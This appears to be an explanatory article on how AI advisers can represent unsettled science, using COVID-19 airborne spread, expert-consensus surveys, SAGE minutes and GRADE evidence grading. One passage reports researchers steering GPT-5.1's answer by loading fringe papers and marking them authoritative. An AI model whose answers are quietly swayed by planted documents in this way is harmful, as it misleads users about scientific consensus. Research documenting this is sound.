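# How AI systems should represent scientific questions whose answers are still unsettled

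## What makes a scientific question unsettled

A scientific question is unsettled when the available evidence does not yet justify a firm answer, or when competent experts disagree about it. Many people now take such questions to an AI adviser, usually a chatbot built on a large language model. Such a model is trained on a large amount of text to produce text, then trained further to make its answers useful. The adviser can err by claiming more than anyone knows or by withholding what researchers have found.

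In the spring of 2020, it was unsettled whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spreads through the air. Public health experts distinguished droplets, which pass between people within about a metre of each other, from aerosols, particles smaller than five micrometres that stay in the air for long periods and travel further. The World Health Organization (WHO) said no in a post quoted in Cosmos' *The COVID-19 spread*: "COVID-19 is not airborne." An aerosol scientist in the same article thought people should assume that it was. The US National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on the Possibility of Bioaerosol Spread of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), a letter to the White House dated 1 April, was more guarded. It reported that the few existing studies were consistent with virus leaving the body in normal breathing, but that researchers had not yet managed to find infectious virus in their air samples.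 In Scientific American's *How Coronavirus Spreads through the Air*, the microbiologist Stanley Perlman asked whether the airborne route mattered clinically, not just whether it could happen. An adviser could also have said "I don't know", which would have been honest from most advisers but of little help to a nurse choosing a mask.

The expert bodies of the pandemic differed widely in kind. WHO, founded in 1948, is the United Nations' health agency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which dates from 1946, is the US government's public health agency. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gathers scientists to advise ministers during a crisis, and first met about COVID-19 in January 2020. Cochrane, which *From Microfiche to Meta‐Analysis* dates to the early 1990s, is an international network of researchers who write systematic reviews. They use an explicit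 method to search for studies of a treatment and, where they can, pool the results.

### Probability, evidence and agreement

The possible answers about airborne spread differ partly because they are about different things. One is the probability that the claim is true, given what one knows. Another is the certainty of the evidence, meaning how sure one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. Medicine's usual scale for this, GRADE, has four levels from high to very low. The third is consensus, wide agreement among the scientists competent to judge, which may differ from the position of an official body. People constantly confuse the three, but a claim can rate high on any one of them and low on another.

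A claim's probability is different from the strength of the evidence behind it. If large, careful trials show that a drug cures one patient in ten, the claim that it will cure the next patient has a probability of about 10%, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. A claim can also be probable on thin evidence. The National Academies cited a study of an earlier outbreak in Hong Kong, where the related SARS virus seemed to have risen through an apartment building on a plume of warm air. In April 2020, someone who knew of that study could reasonably have thought airborne spread of the new virus more likely than not, though the evidence was thin by any standard. Even claims that seem strongly supported can be false. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) drew on a catalogue of 395 once-standard medical practices that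 randomised trials later overturned, and graded almost all of them as strongly supported, based on their standing before the trials.

The level of agreement among scientists does not always match the strength of the evidence. Experts once advised parents to put infants to sleep on their stomachs because they thought this made babies less likely to choke on vomit. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) recounts that large epidemiological studies later found that the position raised the risk of sudden infant death. The advice had rested on little more than a plausible mechanism. Conversely, some scientists still dispute gravitational waves, although theory and experiment have firmly established them.

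People most readily confuse probability with agreement, because agreement on a claim is usually a reason to think it more probable. Agreement can mislead, however. Doctors widely prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs to prevent deaths from heart attacks until a placebo-controlled trial found that the drugs caused more deaths. Agreement can also leave the probability unchanged. Physicists can measure the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism, but no theory predicts it. They largely agree that whether a deeper law explains it is an open question, and this agreement does not make either answer more probable.

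### "I don't know" and "nobody knows"

The field's uncertainty is what nobody yet knows, given all the published evidence, while a model's uncertainty is what an AI system does not know, whether or not anyone else does. A model that answers "nobody knows" to a settled question creates false doubt and gives the user a reason to stop asking. If it answers "I don't know" to an open question, the user will sensibly look for an expert who can answer it, although none exists.

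*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) adds further distinctions. A drive across Manhattan may take 20 minutes or 45 because conditions vary, so the answer should be a range. A model whose training ended in 2023 lacks the details of a car released in 2024, but the manufacturer has them and a search would find them. A question about a car's fuel economy that doesn't specify city or highway driving is ambiguous, and should get two answers or a request to clarify. These cases all differ somewhat from the field's uncertainty, which only new research can reduce. In April 2020, no document contained the share of COVID-19 infections that came from aerosols, and the National Academies pointed out that nobody had fully established that share for any respiratory virus.

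Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, give a small example of a model adding to what physicists report. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant. The physicist's answer was "we don't know yet". The model also said there was no explanation so far, but added that the constant was likely derivable from a deeper theory such as grand unification or string theory. Two experts scored the model's full answer for correctness, one giving it 10 out of 10 and the other 6. So even specialists may disagree about how far an adviser can lean toward one answer to an open question before it misrepresents the field.

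It is still unsettled whether language models have a separate internal signal for questions that nobody can answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a search for one in the activations (the internal numerical states) of six models, distinct from any signal for questions that merely leave out necessary information. A candidate appeared in all six. However, it may partly reflect wording, because unanswerable questions tend to use characteristic words. A crude classifier that used only vocabulary scored 0.94 out of 1 at identifying them. In some of the models, the separate signal disappeared when such cues were removed or when a different layer of the network was read.

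### Ways of being unsettled

Some questions are unsettled because few people have studied them. By April 2022, researchers had registered 3,571 trials of drugs for COVID-19 but only 35 trials of non-drug measures, according to Oxman, Selstø and colleagues (2025), in *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*. Only 17 of those 35 had reported results. Governments had by then imposed stay-at-home orders on an enormous scale, but almost nowhere had they reliably evaluated what the orders achieved.

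Other questions have been studied extensively, but the findings conflict. Oxman and colleagues describe simulations of school closures, some of which suggested that closures reduced transmission in the community and others the opposite. The models could differ in their assumptions about the chance of infection per contact, where children would go instead of school, and the other measures in force. One assumption that helped justify closures was that children were twice as likely as adults to pass on the virus, but later studies of households found little or no difference. Physicists also disagree about high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures where the older theory did not predict it. They have argued over the mechanism for decades. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026), which used language models to map that literature, found that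 support for rival mechanisms differs between families of materials and shifts after major discoveries, so a single answer for all such materials would misdescribe the field.

A question can also be unsettled because experts interpret the same sort of evidence differently, as they did over whether COVID-19 was airborne. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) appeared on 29 March, three days before the National Academies' letter. Both acknowledged that researchers had reported genetic material from the virus in air samples, and both cautioned that this does not show live virus capable of infecting anyone. WHO concluded that health workers should continue taking precautions against droplets and contact, and reserve airborne precautions for procedures that generate aerosols. The National Academies concluded that the finding indicated a possibility of airborne transmission.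 WHO's brief noted that the CDC and its European counterpart already advised airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. Much of this disagreement was about what to presume without the decisive experiment, and rereading the papers could not have resolved that.

A question can belong to more than one of these groups; the airborne question, for example, was also understudied. The grouping still matters for an answer because the user most needs to know why the question is unsettled. It may be that nobody has run the trials, that the result depends on one assumption about children, or that two competent bodies disagree about where the burden of proof lies. "The evidence is mixed" fits every group about equally well, so it doesn't tell the user which reason applies.

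### How a language model comes to its answer

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a passage, and the training adjusts its internal settings to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. Developers then train the model on preferences. People, or other models used in their place, compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Answers that people prefer are often accurate, but not always. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input, so that the model draws on both those documents and its training when it answers.

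None of these stages involves weighing studies as a systematic reviewer would. The result is often sound anyway because, as Collins and colleagues observe, mainstream science dominates what is online about technical subjects. But a model that follows the bulk of the text reflects how often a claim appears, which is a poor measure of the evidence for it. A hundred news stories about one small study add no evidence beyond the study itself.

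In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what models learn when truth and falsehood are equally frequent. The experiments trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment put 59% there. When a single false rule generated all the errors, models of every size put between 43.5% and 48.8% there, so they showed no preference for the truth. These are toy models (at most 86 million parameters in this comparison), and models did slightly prefer the truth to one false rule of a different construction. Krestnikov also tried and failed to establish the mechanism. Still, the pattern is worrying for unsettled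 science, where the most likely error is a consistent one, an assumption that a whole profession shares. Scientific American's *Mounting Evidence Suggests Coronavirus Is Airborne* reported that public health researchers and officials had generally discounted aerosols in respiratory diseases such as influenza since the 1930s. A model trained on their writings would have seen that assumption repeatedly, however few experiments supported it.

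More pre-training does not steadily reduce this problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models saw examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then judged surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models went back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

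Models also learn hedges, words such as "perhaps" that weaken a claim, from their training text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), small models without preference training did not hedge significantly more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones in any of three languages. The one trained on classical Chinese reproduced a courtier's formula, "this foolish minister does not know", on topics it had seen often, because writers on those topics used it as a courtesy. Larger models with preference training do not automatically report the strength of evidence either. Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 openly available models, of up to 70 billion parameters, to grade the evidence behind clinical claims, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical readout of the same models' activations did somewhat better, though mostly by relying on wording.

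Repetition can also mislead models when they retrieve newer documents. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people and places, each with a named source. The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when the social media table appeared twice under the same account name, every model preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When a single copy named two different accounts as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. Repeated text therefore influenced the models far more than a second source did, which is nearly the opposite of how they should weigh evidence. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but mostly did not restore the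 original order, while a method that included further training removed up to 79% of the effect in one small model. The facts were fictional and the models had to choose without reasoning first, so the size of the effect may well differ in a working product.

The choice of documents can also determine a model's answer. Collins and colleagues loaded ten fringe physics papers into a customised version of GPT-5.1 and instructed it to treat them as authoritative. When they asked again whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant, it answered yes, although the underlying model had not changed.

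### How much is unsettled

In medicine, we can roughly estimate how many questions are unsettled. Howick and colleagues took a random sample of 2,428 Cochrane reviews from 2008 to 2021. They found 1,567 treatments and other interventions that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, and for which the reviewers had rated the evidence with GRADE. For 158 of them (10.1%), the evidence on the first-listed main outcome was of high certainty. Only 87 (5.6%) also showed a statistically significant benefit and had the reviewers' endorsement. Where no outcome had high-certainty evidence, the best rating was moderate for 30% of all the interventions, low for 34% and very low for 24%.

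Many of these nine in ten treatments may still work, since low certainty describes the evidence rather than the treatment's effect. Howick and colleagues allow that GRADE may be too demanding, and that doctors and patients may reasonably act on moderate evidence, which about 42% of the interventions had for at least one outcome, if not better. Treatments with dramatic effects may also be under-represented, because their effects are clear without a systematic review. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials*, an older study, used a different measure and reached a similar result. Of the 852 reviews it covered from 2010 and 2011, 58% concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support or refute an intervention. An AI adviser that takes medical questions will therefore meet unsettled ones routinely.

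To answer an unsettled question well, an adviser has to find out how far experts agree and grade the strength of the evidence. It then has to express the remaining uncertainty in words or numbers, taking into account how readers respond to them. Someone also has to test whether the adviser's stated confidence is accurate. The adviser must decide when not to answer, and it must revise its answers when the evidence changes. AI developers and governments have started to set rules for some of this, but the question remains what standards the evidence supports.

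## Finding out how far experts agree

An AI system that says "most experts think so" is making a claim about how many experts agree, but often nobody has measured this. Researchers measure agreement by reading official statements, counting positions in published papers, convening panels or sending out surveys. These methods can give different results for the same question.

### How researchers measure agreement

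Official statements are the easiest evidence of expert opinion to find. But a body such as WHO writes for health ministries in more than 190 countries, and has to consider what hospitals can afford as well as what is true. It publishes the position it settled on, and rarely says how many of the experts it consulted disagreed.

Literature counts measure agreement by the positions scientists take in their papers. The best known is a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues, who rated 11,944 abstracts on climate change. About two thirds took no position on whether humans are warming the planet. Of the rest, 97% endorsed the view that they are. The abstracts that took no position did little to weaken that conclusion, since researchers seldom restate what all their readers accept. On a newer question, the lack of a stated position could just as well mean that the researchers had no view. These studies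 also count papers rather than people, so a prolific laboratory may be counted thirty times.

Panels bring experts together to work out a joint answer. In the Delphi method, organisers ask a group the same questions in several rounds, show the members a summary of everyone's answers after each round, and let them revise. The answers usually converge, but it is hard to tell whether the members persuaded each other or just gave way. The result also depends heavily on whom the organisers invited.

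Surveys ask scientists directly, but most scientists ignore them. A survey of experts on the origin of COVID-19 had only 168 participants, a response rate of about 15%. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tried to get more responses by asking for ten seconds of each scientist's time (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, 2024). In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to one statement, that science has established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Nearly all the invitations came from an academic at the scientist's own institution. The scientists answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the software recorded only the answer, the institution and the broad field. Within four weeks, 6,807 scientists (33.9%) had answered.

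Of these, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed. That looks low for a claim that hardly any competent scientist disputes, and lack of expertise does not explain it, because physicists agreed at about the same rate (93.5%) as everyone else. Vickers and colleagues suggest other reasons. Some scientists hold that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt. One participant explained that the virus triggered the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also caused it. Some people enjoy being contrary, and a few may have clicked the first option, which was "strongly disagree". So 93% in a survey of this kind may be about as close to unanimity as a large group of scientists gets, and it would be a mistake to report the other 7% as a rival school of thought.

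The survey may also overstate agreement, because late respondents agreed less often than early ones. Agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 responses, which implies that only about 89% of later respondents agreed. If the two thirds who never answered resembled the late respondents, agreement among all those invited would be nearer 91%. The difference is small here, but it could be large on a contested question, where people with a minority view may have more reason to keep quiet. Agreement also varied by place, and was 78% at Argentina's national research council, for reasons that remain unclear.

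The method is quick enough to use in an emergency. A later survey of astrobiologists collected 30% of the possible responses within 72 hours. By January 2025, according to Linköping University (2025), the network had grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 researchers, but its organisers were still looking for permanent funding. Someone would also have to decide whose opinion counts. Vickers and colleagues defend asking scientists broadly, partly because people have used the label "true expert" to shut out important voices, and partly because small groups of specialists can become echo chambers. But on a technical question, such as a mechanism of infection, most physicists have no view of their own and would pass on what they had read.

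### Agreement that is not independent

The value of experts' agreement depends on whether they reached their views independently, which none of these methods shows directly. Suppose that 101 experts each judge a yes-or-no question independently, with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If instead 100 of them repeat the first one's answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, although a poll will find perfect agreement.

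In real groups of experts, errors are partly correlated. If n experts estimate a number and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For a hundred experts and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five independent estimates.

Official bodies routinely copy each other in this way, often sensibly, since few countries can review every question themselves. In a review for the Royal College of Nursing during the pandemic, Dinah Gould and Edward Purssell of City University, London, found that the UK's infection-control guidance still named droplets and hands as the main route of infection, "based on early advice" from WHO. A chatbot that found the same statement on the UK and WHO websites could easily have counted one judgment as two. Shared training can have the same effect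 without any copying. Vickers and colleagues recall that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A survey of American geologists in 1950 would have found broad but mistaken agreement that continents do not drift.

### Whether COVID-19 was airborne

On 23 February 2020, WHO said the COVID-19 virus spread in small droplets, which people breathe in at close range or pick up from surfaces. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of the agency's wording, notes that the statement did not mention aerosols. On 28 March, WHO published a post that began "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and added that the droplets "are too heavy to hang in the air".

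Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Brisbane who had long advised WHO, organised a group of 36 specialists to object. WHO's infection-control advisers met them in early April. Some participants later told the New York Times that a few firm advocates of handwashing had dominated the discussion, and the advice did not change. In Britain a similar objection came from inside the advisory system. Barry Jones, a doctor who spoke for an alliance that campaigned for airborne precautions, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that SAGE's Environmental Modelling Group had advised on 14 April that the virus was likely to spread by aerosol. The group had also put the boundary between aerosols and droplets at 100 micrometres rather than the usual 5. This mattered greatly in practice because anything above the boundary was assumed to fall to the ground nearby. Jones said that the advice "was ignored".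 He had a stake in the matter, but his account suggests that experts were divided by discipline from very early on.

On 6 July 2020 Morawska and Donald Milton, a specialist in airborne infection, published an appeal in the journal *Clinical Infectious Diseases* with the support of 239 scientists. They admitted that the evidence for airborne spread was incomplete, but pointed out that it was just as incomplete for large droplets and contaminated surfaces. In a brief issued three days later, WHO still treated droplets as the main route, but said for the first time that aerosol transmission outside medical settings, in crowded and badly ventilated rooms, "cannot be ruled out".

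On Friday 18 September the CDC revised its web page on transmission to say that small airborne particles were among the main ways the virus spread, and that they could travel further than six feet. The following Monday it withdrew the text, saying that someone had posted a draft by mistake. A new version on 5 October said that the virus could sometimes spread through the air over longer distances, in enclosed spaces with poor ventilation. A chatbot that searched the CDC's website would have given one answer on 20 September and another on 22 September, although there was no new evidence.

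WHO changed its position more slowly. On 20 October 2020 it stated that aerosol transmission "can occur" in places such as restaurants, choir practices and nightclubs. On 30 April 2021 it said that aerosols could stay suspended or travel more than a metre. It first used the word "airborne" on 23 December 2021, 21 months after the "FACT" post, when it updated its web page without announcing it.

Part of the trouble was the word "airborne". Physicists used it to describe how a particle moves, but hospital infection-control teams also used it to mean a set of precautions, including respirators and isolation rooms, reserved for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether COVID-19 was airborne while agreeing about much of the physics. In April 2024 WHO published a report on terminology, developed with the public health agencies of the United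 States, China, Europe and Africa. The report abandoned the 5-micrometre boundary and introduced the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of every size. These travel "through the air", and people then either inhale them or have them land on the eyes, nose or mouth.

### Two mistakes in one post

Anyone who took the March post as the view of science made the first mistake of treating an official position as a consensus. The CDC's precautions and the National Academies' letter already suggested the opposite, and nobody had surveyed the relevant scientists. The July appeal does not show a consensus on the other side either, because we don't know how many scientists saw the letter and declined to join its 239 signatories. An honest report of expert opinion in the summer of 2020 would have said that most people who study aerosols thought airborne spread was important, but many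 who run infection control in hospitals did not.

WHO itself made the second mistake, treating the absence of proof as disproof. Researchers had not yet managed to grow live virus from air samples. How much that failure counts against airborne spread depends on how likely it would be even if the virus did spread through the air. Sampling devices can damage a virus, and the air in a room dilutes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gave airborne spread a 50% chance and expected sampling to miss live virus nine times in ten even if it was there. A failed search should then lower that chance only to about 47%. In August 2020 a team at the University of Florida, using a gentler sampler, reported live virus in the air of a hospital room, between two and almost five metres from the patients.

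WHO defended itself by saying it needed solid evidence before changing its advice to the whole world. Benedetta Allegranzi, its technical lead on infection control, said in July 2020 that the agency had for some time considered airborne transmission possible but not supported by clear evidence. Outside the agency, Michael Klompas and two colleagues made a more specific case in the medical journal *JAMA* that month, arguing that COVID-19 did not behave like a typical airborne disease. Each infected person infected two or three others on average, about as many as with influenza, whereas a person with measles may infect more than a dozen. Most close contacts of a COVID-19 patient also did not catch the disease. The argument was reasonable but not decisive, because tuberculosis is airborne and spreads slowly, and the average can be two or three even when a few people infect dozens in one room.

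It is also reasonable to expect a high standard of evidence from an agency whose advice can cause a worldwide shortage of respirators. But WHO applied that standard only to the claim that COVID-19 was airborne, and not to its own claim that it wasn't, which had no better evidence behind it. If the agency had written in March what Allegranzi said in July, that airborne spread was possible but unproven, it could have given the same advice without having to retract anything. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, said in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier on the evidence it had.

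### One view for ministers

Like WHO, SAGE gave a single view, although its audience was much smaller. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists took part in its work. Its minutes, which were its official written output, took the form of a consensus statement. The practice goes back to a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended that governments receive one "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

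In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report on political decision-making for the UK's independent public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2025) found that SAGE's minutes left out minority and dissenting opinions. Officials who relied on them could believe that all the participants held the view stated. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SAGE's modelling group, told the inquiry that presenting a single view would steer policy in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended that. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer and SAGE's co-chair, accepted that this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that he and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had described the range of opinion to the Prime Minister in person. Those briefings helped only the people who attended them or saw a record of them.

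SAGE's defenders thought that critics had misunderstood the word "consensus". One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) described the group's task as distilling the current science clearly and accurately, and argued that publishing the minutes and evidence invited outsiders to say where SAGE was wrong. Whitty likewise said that SAGE should report a consensus only where scientific opinion had one, and otherwise indicate the spread of views. Hallett's finding suggests that the minutes often failed to do this. Outsiders can challenge a published consensus, but they cannot easily learn from it which parts the members had doubted.

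Even so, Hallett judged that the practice was effective on balance. One participant estimated that it added at most about two days, and recording every variant of opinion would have taken much longer. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the practice by arguing that a prime minister who hears several conflicting opinions will ask which one to listen to, then decide based on one person's view. The same could happen to someone who asks a chatbot about a treatment and gets five positions with no indication of how widely experts hold each one.

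There were easy ways to keep the benefit of a consensus while losing less information. SAGE sometimes attached a confidence rating to a statement, and Whitty thought it should have done so thoroughly from the start. The Scottish government's advisory group also usually gave a consensus, but said so when it had none. For future emergencies, Hallett recommends that minutes record the group's level of confidence, highlight the uncertainties and explain their causes.

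She also found that the consensus came from a narrower group than it might have, because the organisers tended to choose scientists they already knew. Leon Danon, a member of the modelling group, said that researchers from two London institutions had dominated it and that this had made its advice less robust. This is the problem of correlated errors again, and a confidence rating would not have revealed it, because people who share assumptions can all be sincerely confident.

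Hospital guidance on infection came from a different body, the Infection Prevention and Control Cell. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on the health services, published in March 2026, were harsher. According to its *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the initial guidance was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider how far it spread through the air. BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* reported that the cell had kept to its position even when an official at Public Health England recommended better masks as a precaution. The mask advice did not change until January 2022.

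The remedy in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* deals with both mistakes in WHO's post. The body that writes such guidance should include experts in the science of viral transmission as well as clinicians, which makes it harder to mistake one profession's assumption for general agreement. It should also allow for every plausible route of transmission until there is sufficient evidence to rule one out. An adviser could follow this rule about precautions while still telling users that a route is unproven. The rule also doesn't require the experts to agree. When the inquiry declined to make an early recommendation on masks, after its hearings on hospitals had closed, it observed that there was still "not unanimity" among experts and witnesses about how COVID-19 spreads (UK Covid-19 Inquiry ruling).

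### Measuring agreement with a language model

A language model can count positions in a literature too large for any team of people to read. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* describes how a group based mainly at MIT did this for high-temperature superconductivity. They began with 179,538 papers on superconductors from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, roughly 18,000. Software sorted the abstracts into topics, which physicists refined into nine candidate mechanisms. Given 25 examples labelled by experts, a language model scored each paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each mechanism. It found that 5,446 papers supported at least one mechanism, and these supported 1.79 on average.

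The most common explanations of superconductivity in the count were magnetic fluctuations, vibrations of the crystal lattice, and strong interactions between electrons. Lattice vibrations, which explain ordinary superconductors, were the dominant explanation in the early decades. After the discovery of the copper-based materials called cuprates in the late 1980s, support for magnetic fluctuations and electron interactions rose rapidly. When physicists found superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s, support for lattice vibrations rose again. An adviser with this information could tell a user which explanations are in contention for each material, which is far more useful than saying only that scientists disagree.

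Papers on cuprates outnumber those on any other family, so the map's pooled total mostly reflects opinion about cuprates. The researchers therefore also analysed each family separately. They warn that a mechanism with few papers is not necessarily wrong. Selecting papers by citations favours ideas that were fashionable, and scientists also influence one another through citations. On a test set of 50 papers, rewording the instructions or changing the randomness of the output hardly changed the scores. Switching to a different language model changed them most. Such tests show that the reading is stable, but not that it is accurate, since a model can misread the same sentence the same way each time. A survey of the physicists, using the ten-second method, would be a natural check.

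### When the mainstream misleads

Most users will never see such a map. They will ask a chatbot, which will answer from whatever its training and search results contain. For example, Collins and colleagues put five questions about the fine-structure constant to GPT-5.1, and a physicist answered the same five. Only the first, about a deeper law, was open, and the model's answer leaned towards yes. On the other four, the physicist answered either no or that there was no known connection, and the model's answers largely matched. When asked whether one can express the constant through the Madelung constant, a number from the theory of crystals, the model answered that no relationship was known. It also described a link to the golden ratio as coincidence.

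The two experts who marked the answers gave those four 7 to 9 out of 10, differing by one point each time, but they were four points apart on the open question. This is weak evidence, because there were only two markers and five questions, and the published wording is ChatGPT's summary of longer answers. A plausible reason for the model's lean is that physicists who suspect a deeper law exists write papers proposing one, while hardly anyone publishes a paper to say that they don't know. The text on an open question therefore consists largely of proposed answers, and a model trained on it may sound more hopeful than the field is.

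The tendency of models to reproduce mainstream science helped on the golden ratio. Plenty of papers derive the fine-structure constant from numerical patterns, many of them on viXra, an archive for alternative views. A model that gave each paper equal weight would have produced a false balance, making a poorly supported view look as strong as a well-supported one. Journalists covered climate science with this false balance for years. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. A bias towards the mainstream protects users from that error, as long as the answers draw on ordinary scientific papers and not on a set chosen to mislead.

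The same bias can produce a false consensus, in which a disputed claim appears as the view of all competent scientists. In April 2020 the mainstream text on COVID-19 described the virus as spreading by droplets, and much of it repeated WHO. A model that reproduced this text would have presented a wrong answer as if experts agreed on it. The bias is also little help where hardly any text exists. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up an imaginary detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. The models had no mainstream answer to reproduce. Only one or two of the write-ups mentioned that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none mentioned that LIGO could not detect such a system.

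Mainstream opinion is a good guide when many groups have tested a claim separately, but a poor one when they have mostly repeated it. An adviser can often tell which by tracing the statements back to their evidence. In April 2020, a few minutes' reading would have shown that the UK guidance rested on WHO's, and that WHO and the National Academies drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Whether an AI adviser should still have put WHO's advice first is partly a question of policy. Either way, it could have reported that WHO said the virus was not airborne, that the CDC was taking airborne precautions in hospitals, that many aerosol scientists thought WHO was mistaken, and that nobody had yet run the experiment that would settle the question.

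## Grading the strength of the evidence

Experts can agree on a claim that has very little evidence behind it, so an adviser also needs a way to judge the evidence itself. One such method is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations, including WHO, have adopted it, according to Cochrane's handbook for reviewers. GRADE separates how sure one can be about an effect from what to do about it, two judgments that people tend to confuse.

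### How GRADE works

Each GRADE rating covers all the studies of one treatment's effect on one outcome. A drug can have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes.

The starting level depends on the kind of study. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who didn't, start at low because the two groups may differ in ways that statistical correction can't fully remove. Some reviewers use a newer checklist that starts observational studies at high, but they normally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, which brings the rating back to low.

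Reviewers next consider five reasons to lower the rating. Each usually lowers it by one level, or by two if the problem is very serious. The lowest possible rating is "very low".

- **Risk of bias** covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, describe a review of steroids for pneumonia in which six weaker trials suggested that the drugs shorten a hospital stay by 4.4 days, and three sounder ones suggested one day. The sounder trials carried most of the weight, so the reviewers relied on them alone and kept the rating. If the weaker trials had dominated, the rating would have dropped.
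- **Inconsistency** means that the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness** means that the studies tested somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision** means that there were too few participants or events to narrow down the effect.
- **Publication bias** arises when disappointing results stay in a drawer. US regulators judged 38 of 74 registered antidepressant trials to be positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as if they were positive.

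Reviewers can also raise a rating for three reasons, which apply mainly to observational studies. One is a large effect. As a rough guide, reviewers may add one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk fivefold. Cochrane's handbook gives observational studies of bicycle helmets as an example of moderate certainty, because wearers' odds of a head injury were about 0.31 times those of non-wearers. The evidence against putting infants to sleep on their fronts also qualifies for a higher rating, since their odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high as for infants on their backs.

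Another reason is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect. This pattern can mislead, as when several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The last reason applies when every plausible bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Core GRADE, a simplified version that the BMJ published in 2025, omits this reason.

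The result is one of four levels of certainty. At high certainty, reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is.

These steps show the reasoning, but they still require judgment. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that rated a study as having a high risk of bias if it failed one, two and three items, respectively. They consider a threshold above two questionable, and doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number. Two careful teams can therefore grade the same trials differently, and a reader learns more from their reasons than from the grade.

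Deciding what to recommend is a separate step from grading the evidence. In GRADE, a recommendation is strong when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, or the reverse, and conditional when the balance is closer. The decision depends on the certainty of the evidence, but also on patients' values, cost, feasibility and fairness. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise that low-certainty evidence should lead to a conditional recommendation in all but special circumstances. Weak evidence can therefore still support a recommendation to act, but in the spring of 2020 health agencies repeatedly let the public take "the evidence is weak" to mean "don't do it."

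### "No evidence" for masks

On Friday 3 April 2020, the CDC recommended that all Americans cover their faces in public. The following Monday, WHO advised that healthy people did not need to, because there was "currently no evidence" that masks in the wider community would protect them, Business Insider reported. In Britain, an official at Public Health England said there was "very little evidence of widespread benefit", according to Full Fact's *Do face masks protect against the new coronavirus?* (2020). That week, one agency was in favour of masks and two were against, and the two against disagreed about whether any evidence existed.

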